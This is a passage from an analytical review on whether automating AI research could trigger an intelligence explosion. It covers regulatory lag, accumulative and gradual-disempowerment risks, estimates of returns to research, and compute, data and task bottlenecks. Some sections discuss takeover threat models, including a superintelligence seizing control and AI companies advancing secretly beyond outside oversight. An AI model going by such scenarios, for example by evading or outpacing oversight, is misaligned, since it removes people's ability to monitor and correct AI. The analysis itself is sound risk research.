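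Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also left open whether the lower grades have to come first. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading to any broader transformation. A radical advance might transform everything at once, in which case society would get no smaller shocks as a warning.

### Laws and schools take years to change

Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* made the worry about the speed of change famous. The title, modelled on "culture shock", is his term for the stress and disorientation that people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". Legal scholars have a similar worry about the law, which they call the pacing problem. After a technology spreads, evidence of harm builds up, legislators debate and pass a law, regulators write detailed rules, and courts decide what the rules mean. By then the technology may have changed so much that the rules no longer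 fit it.

The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models of that kind. Legislators added some during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

Acting sooner has its own difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive.

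Education is slow in a different way, because people have to choose what to learn years before they use it. At the pace METR measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double nearly seven times during a four-year degree, making it more than 100 times as long by graduation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. During that time, people would have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, claims to resources in space, and whether some digital beings deserve moral consideration.

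The history of nuclear weapons illustrates what a tenfold speedup in technology could mean. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, that would have taken about eight months. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the test, in 1968. If technology had moved ten times as fast in those years while diplomacy kept its usual pace, the treaty would have come after 230 years' worth of technical progress.

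This is a strong argument for preparing early, but it is about disruption during an intelligence explosion, so it does not show that disruption would come first. Toffler's version does not depend on an explosion, because institutions can fall behind whenever technology changes faster than they do.

Governments can also act faster than the pacing problem suggests. Italy's data-protection regulator blocked ChatGPT under existing privacy law in March 2023, four months after its release. Laws against fraud and negligence also cover new technology without being rewritten. Delay is most dangerous where no existing law applies, or where harm is quick and irreversible.

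### How small losses could add up

Accounts of an AI catastrophe often end with one decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a second, "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which AI causes a series of limited disruptions that spread because societies' systems depend on one another. An attack on a power grid, for example, can also stop payments and hospital care. Some of the effects then reinforce themselves, as when surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

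In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, people do not believe what they are told, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

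An obvious objection to this view is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any of them were, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly became global. The pandemic only partly supports this argument, because it spread everywhere within months but world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

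Losses accumulate when damage outpaces repair. If disruptions took away 5 percent of a society's capacity to recover each year and repairs restored 3 percent, half would be gone in about 34 years. If repairs restored 5 percent, nothing would accumulate. Nobody has measured these rates, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and better monitoring to find out how such risks combine. The accumulative route is coherent, but there is not yet an estimate of how likely it is.

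### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a collapse or a hostile machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. It is also because companies and states need people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. If AI could do the work instead, people might lose their influence in stages:

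1. Companies replace workers with AI, which is easy to copy and never gets tired. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages, which make up about 60 percent of output in the United States, become a smaller share. People have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
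4. The companies that gain from all this use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Expectations could speed up the disruption. If people expect AI to take over an occupation soon, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then have to rely on AI even more. Laws that are slow to adapt could add to the pressure to use AI, because employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people but face few equivalents when they use AI.

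Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows tenfold while wages fall from 60 percent of output to 12 percent, workers earn twice as much in total but have much less say in what the economy produces. If wages fall to 3 percent, workers earn half as much and may also have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Redistribution or widespread share ownership could keep people well off in either case, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would preserve people's influence. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

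Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. People have resisted in the past. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects some groups to depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others lose their jobs or autonomy and organise against it.

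This criticism is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and boycotts, but expect them to lose their force once employers can replace the strikers. The Luddites' example is not very reassuring either, since they did not stop the machines.

Jedlička's more original point is that expecting superhuman AI could set off conflict, new laws or an arms race before anyone has built it, just as a bank with sound finances can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls the response a "social singularity" if it is powerful enough to redirect AI development. By definition it can come before a technological singularity, and it might prevent one. Today's protests are too small to halt AI, as Jedlička admits, and upheavals of this kind are hard to predict.

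Gradual disempowerment could easily come after AI research is automated, because it requires AI that can replace people in most of their work. It is better understood as a way things could go badly without an intelligence explosion than as a disruption that must come before one.

### Could AI research be automated first?

The biggest challenge to this view is that AI companies might automate their own work before anyone else's. Chan and colleagues think this may well happen. AI companies have several advantages that hospitals and schools lack. Their research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. They also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and a strong competitive reason to automate it.

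The companies also use new systems internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing, because existing reporting rules either do not properly cover internal research or do not specify what companies must report. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company that kept a model internal for six months would be ahead of the public by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

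In a brief exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the rest of the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy would be harder today because training a leading model takes huge data centres and thousands of employees. But outsiders could know that a company was making progress without knowing how much.

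This weakens the argument from continuity more than the others. Christiano is probably right that slightly worse systems will exist first, but an AI company could use them only internally, to improve their successors, for the short time before they are replaced. The world economy might then look almost normal until the explosion was well under way, and the four-year doubling he predicts might never happen.

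The argument from low thresholds holds up better, at least for computer security. A model that can write and test complicated software can also find weaknesses in it. Much of the ability that helps automate AI research therefore also helps attackers.

Whether serious disruption is likely to come before full automation of AI research depends on the kind of disruption. Serious cyberattacks can come first, and some have already happened. Economy-wide unemployment or a lasting loss of political influence could come before or after, because both depend on how quickly employers and governments adopt AI.

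### Does talk of an explosion distract from present harm?

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence distract from the harm AI already does. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics argue that the public, the press and legislators have limited attention, so the more they worry about extinction, the less they will worry about discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. The critics also resent that such warnings can imply that present harms matter less. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

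Kasirzadeh thinks separating the two kinds of risk is a mistake, because present harms may be the early stages of a later catastrophe. She proposes that specialised bodies watch for harms that build up in each sector, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. Even someone who finds her collapse scenario far-fetched could support this, since the specialised bodies would be useful anyway.

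The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

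Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, even after seeing headlines about catastrophe. The headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about present ones, which suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about current problems. But the experiments measured only what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage or how legislators and research funders divide their time and money. A parliament with time to pass only one AI law may still have to choose between current problems and future ones, even if voters are worried about both.

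## Whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder

If AI did all AI research, two effects would work against each other. Better software would let a company run more artificial researchers on the same chips, but each discovery might also make the next one harder to find. People who expect an intelligence explosion stress the first effect, and sceptics stress the second. A standard equation in economics includes both, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate its parameters for AI.

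### The condition for acceleration

The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency, and E is the amount of research labour, while λ and β are the two numbers in Ord's formula for the growth exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The effect of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

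(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 1, the growth rate halves every time the software becomes twice as good.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of A halves the computation the software needs to run. The same chips can then run twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. This makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

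Chan and colleagues derive the same condition for improvements that make AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. To do so, they must treat a gain in capability as worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. Suppose software has improved at a steady rate while the research workforce also grew at a steady rate. The growth rate in the second equation can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by that of E. In other words, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

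### Falling productivity in other fields

The best-known evidence on β comes from "Are ideas getting harder to find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found the pattern that Thorstad describes in chips and drug development, and found it in agriculture too.

That is not enough to show that r is below 1. The eighteenfold rise in semiconductor research that Thorstad cites, from 1971 to 2014, is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. So semiconductors, the sceptics' favourite example of ideas getting harder to find, are also an example of very high returns to research. The figure of five overstates what labour alone could achieve, because Bloom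 and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, extended down to 0.73 and 0.38 respectively.

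Progress in computer chess is much better documented, because ratings of chess programs go back decades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the other estimates with an earlier one for chess, which was only 0.83.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort for language models by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute since late 2022. Staff numbers doubled about 1.2 times a year and compute about 1.9 times. Compute takes up roughly two thirds of companies' research spending, so total effort, weighted by spending, doubled about 1.7 times a year. Software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. The method based on papers gave 1.89 for the same field. Changing the measure of effort can therefore halve the estimate and move it from above the threshold to below it.

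### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues get their tenfold speed-up after full automation by averaging the central estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

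| Doubling | Months it takes | Months elapsed | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times today's |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, what took a year at the start takes about five weeks, and software is 512 times as good. If the trend continued, A would become infinite less than two months later.

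The example's λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but they hope that errors in λ and β largely cancel out in their ratio, which the data constrain more tightly than either number alone.

But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. If r stays at 1.39, as in the example, but λ is 0.6, then β is 0.43 and the difference is 0.17. Each doubling then takes 89 percent as long as the one before, and a tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. Progress still accelerates, but governments would have more than twice as long to react.

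### Why the true value could be lower or higher

All these estimates come from years in which companies were also buying far more compute, so the two causes of progress are hard to separate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big models than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect by retraining old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Without growth in compute, much of that progress might never have appeared. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where better algorithms add nothing once they have outrun the available compute.

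Experiments need chips as well as researchers, and a software explosion would multiply only the researchers. Under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the lack of extra chips cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates count only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a model, which account for much recent progress. Language models also draw on outside research. Their "residual connections", for example, owe a lot to work on computer vision. University research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so counting it could lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r.

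In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to correct for several of these problems one at a time. They started with an estimate for computer vision, the area with the best data on AI training.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
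| Gains after pretraining count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 is above the threshold, but not by enough to inspire much confidence. Leaving out the adjustment for gains after pretraining lowers it to about 0.8, while leaving out the adjustment for the scale of hardware instead raises it to about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 percent that progress would at first accelerate.

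The equation itself may also fail when research progresses very quickly. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

### How fast and how far progress could go

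Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that once AI could do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware never grew. They put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden later asked how dramatic the result would be.

Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. They expect this to speed up software progress immediately by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The gain is far less than 900-fold because the copies would share the same compute and duplicate one another's work. They base this estimate partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

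After this first jump, r determines whether progress gets faster still. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends. To guess how far away those limits are, Davidson and Houlden compared AI with people. They assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher would take about 10²⁸ operations. A person's brain uses roughly 10²⁴ to learn over a lifetime, so matching its efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. They think further gains are possible, since a brain receives little data for its size and much of what a person learns is irrelevant to their job. They allow for a total gain of between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold (10⁶ to 10¹⁶), and they admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

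They then ran the model many times with values from these ranges. The table shows how often the model produced, in a short time, AI progress that would take several years at the recent pace.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI. By their rough calculation, the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* is faster than those in about 80 percent of their simulations.

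These forecasts depend less on r than they might seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress, so with no growth in compute, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. At the median first jump, to eight times the recent speed, that takes nine months, even if r is exactly 1 and progress never accelerates again. An r above 1 matters much more for the ten-year forecast. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 should doubt a runaway loop, but could still expect an explosion in the looser sense of years of progress within months.

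### A threshold that AI has not yet reached

These calculations all assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps researchers enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Research effort and software efficiency both roughly tripled each year in the period studied, so the return to research was about 1. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. If companies stopped adding people and chips, better AI would have to triple research effort each year by itself to maintain this pace. A seven-point gain would therefore have to make research three times as productive, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

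To see how close AI has come to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold of 15 percent per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

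Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and research also depends on things other than engineers' labour, so 9 percent is a generous figure for the whole period. But it is an average, and the benefit of each extra point seems to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate instead of a tripling raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which AI might already have passed. The growth rate of research effort matters just as much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding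 had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is above 15 percent.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The basic equation treats all researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

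In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more and more tasks but has to divide the same amount of compute among them. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

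For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and got a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Together these give a return of 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

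Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the calculation for capability is less direct. It uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which since 2023 have doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to compute, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold. The 60 percent figure is shaky because it comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, while real research projects can take months.

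Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers:

| Which return is above 1? | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

As Tadepalli points out, the 49 percent figure is the share of simulations that produced an explosion within ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of one. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 percent of the simulations. At the central estimates, slowing efficiency gains by only about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

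The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and that need could make an explosion less likely. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it cannot describe what would happen after full automation, which Chan and colleagues examine, as do Davidson and Houlden.

### Why the answers differ, and what would narrow them

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research is accelerating by itself now, while Chan and colleagues ask whether it would do so after full automation. Research could accelerate by itself after full automation even if it isn't doing so now.

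The disagreement is mostly about measurement. Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent a year, for gains that don't depend on scale, to a factor of 3.2 a year, for the falling cost of running models. The lowest estimate would put the return for efficiency at about 0.1, and the highest would put it at about 1.4. Dropping the lowest and keeping the relative weights of the others raises the combined return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

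Better data on efficiency would therefore narrow the gap more than better data on any other input to these models. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

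AI companies already have much of the information needed to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI systems. The spending breakdown matters because r is a ratio that compares software progress with the effort behind it, so a precise figure for progress is of limited use without an equally good figure for effort.

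Even perfect company records would come from a period of rapidly growing compute, so they could not show directly how well research would go with a fixed supply. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much the budget affects what they discover. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full test would require a training run as large as those behind the leading models, which few organisations besides the AI companies could afford.

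## Whether compute, human tasks and time would slow the loop

Even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, other problems could slow the loop. Artificial researchers might run short of data or of chips for experiments, depend on people for some tasks, or have to wait months for a training run to finish.

### Chips for experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Vans and drivers are complements, so a delivery company with ten vans gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. Researchers and compute could be either. Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose and design them well, or every promising idea might eventually need a test on thousands of chips, however clever the researcher.

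Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, companies use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort grows when the number of researchers rises but compute stays the same, assuming both inputs have equal weight.

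| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ and got two opposite answers. They used figures on staff numbers, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

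When Whitfill and Wu treated raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of costs. When inputs are substitutes, buyers shift their spending towards whichever gets cheaper.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the biggest training runs become a thousand times larger. A small experiment would then cost a tenth as much, but a full-size one would cost a hundred times as much. Measured this way, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet wages still fell as a share of costs. Companies apparently could not use researchers in place of experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable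 from zero, which would make researchers and full-size experiments almost perfect complements.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The version with full-size experiments depends on a doubtful assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have. The estimate for raw compute is also fragile, since σ falls to 0.89, just below the threshold,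 if chip prices are calculated another way.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, AI labour alone could set off an explosion only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The most promising way around the compute limit is to learn from smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But this one-off gain would not change whether growth explodes. That would require AI to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. More efficient algorithms would not be enough by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

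### What companies' own progress suggests

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI used 9.4 × 10²⁶ to train GPT-6 Astra.

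Anthropic evidently stayed at the frontier without the largest training runs, which makes it less likely that useful experiments must keep getting larger. However, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a company needs most of its chips to test ideas. This suggests that a compute shortage would affect experiments more than final training runs.

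METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. Allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half.

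Tadepalli illustrates the point with a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the case where σ is 1. Quadrupling labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same, and four times as fast if compute quadruples too. A company could therefore speed up a lot while it is adding chips, but get much less from the same AI once its chip supply stops growing.

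Another problem is that some algorithms help only at large scale, as the retraining of old designs showed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against an explosion from software alone but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Our World in Data reports that training compute grows 4.3-fold a year over the long run, which is only about 1.4-fold in three months but more than 6,000-fold in six years. Frequent measurements would therefore include few gains that came from growing scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would show whether his guess is right.

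### Tasks that AI cannot do

When Thorstad imagined AI doing nine tenths of a project instantaneously, the project became ten times as fast and could not get any faster. The general formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instantaneous |
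|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI already does 90 percent of the work on a project 100 times as fast as people, making the AI even faster speeds up the project little. Giving it nine tenths of the remaining work as well makes the whole project more than five times as fast as before. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same reasoning to science and concludes that even infinitely powerful AI could not speed it up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI does. That limit rises as f rises, and companies are trying to raise f.

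Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, says AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. All three can differ between fields, so the same AI might transform software design while doing much less for cancer treatment.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links". In their model of the American economy, machines take over more and more tasks and improve quickly at them, but total output still depends on the tasks that people do. Growth accelerates, but slowly. Output is about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 percent higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti based these figures on decades of past automation, so the figures are more informative about the whole economy than about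 a company that automates its own research within a few years.

The software can also contain weak links. Suppose two processes in training a model each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and cannot improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, causing "growth spurts". They expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, as when AI makes a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with a new design. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A growth spurt could easily look like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

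### Software and chips together

A loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself may accelerate in combination with another. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips makes progress in that technology 0.8 percent faster and progress in the other 0.3 percent faster. Alone, each technology has a growth exponent p of 0.8, so its growth would slow over time. When both improve by 1 percent, progress in each becomes 1.1 percent faster, so together they have a p of 1.1 and growth accelerates.

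Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for an explosion in a 2026 paper on networks of technologies that improve one another. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his coauthors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. It is unclear how fast automation would be, since there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

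Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach to include the revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop can operate within a single company long before AI noticeably affects the whole economy. They cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a shortage of compute need not halt progress.

But the hardware loop is slow, and companies need data centres to house the chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

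### Data and slow feedback

Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may be progress in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

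These experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of what a leading model uses. If the result holds at larger scales, a loop that improves only the recipes would leave out the main source of past gains in pretraining. Some of the work on data is easy to automate, because an AI system can write and test programs that filter out bad text. Other gains came from collecting more internet text, but Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

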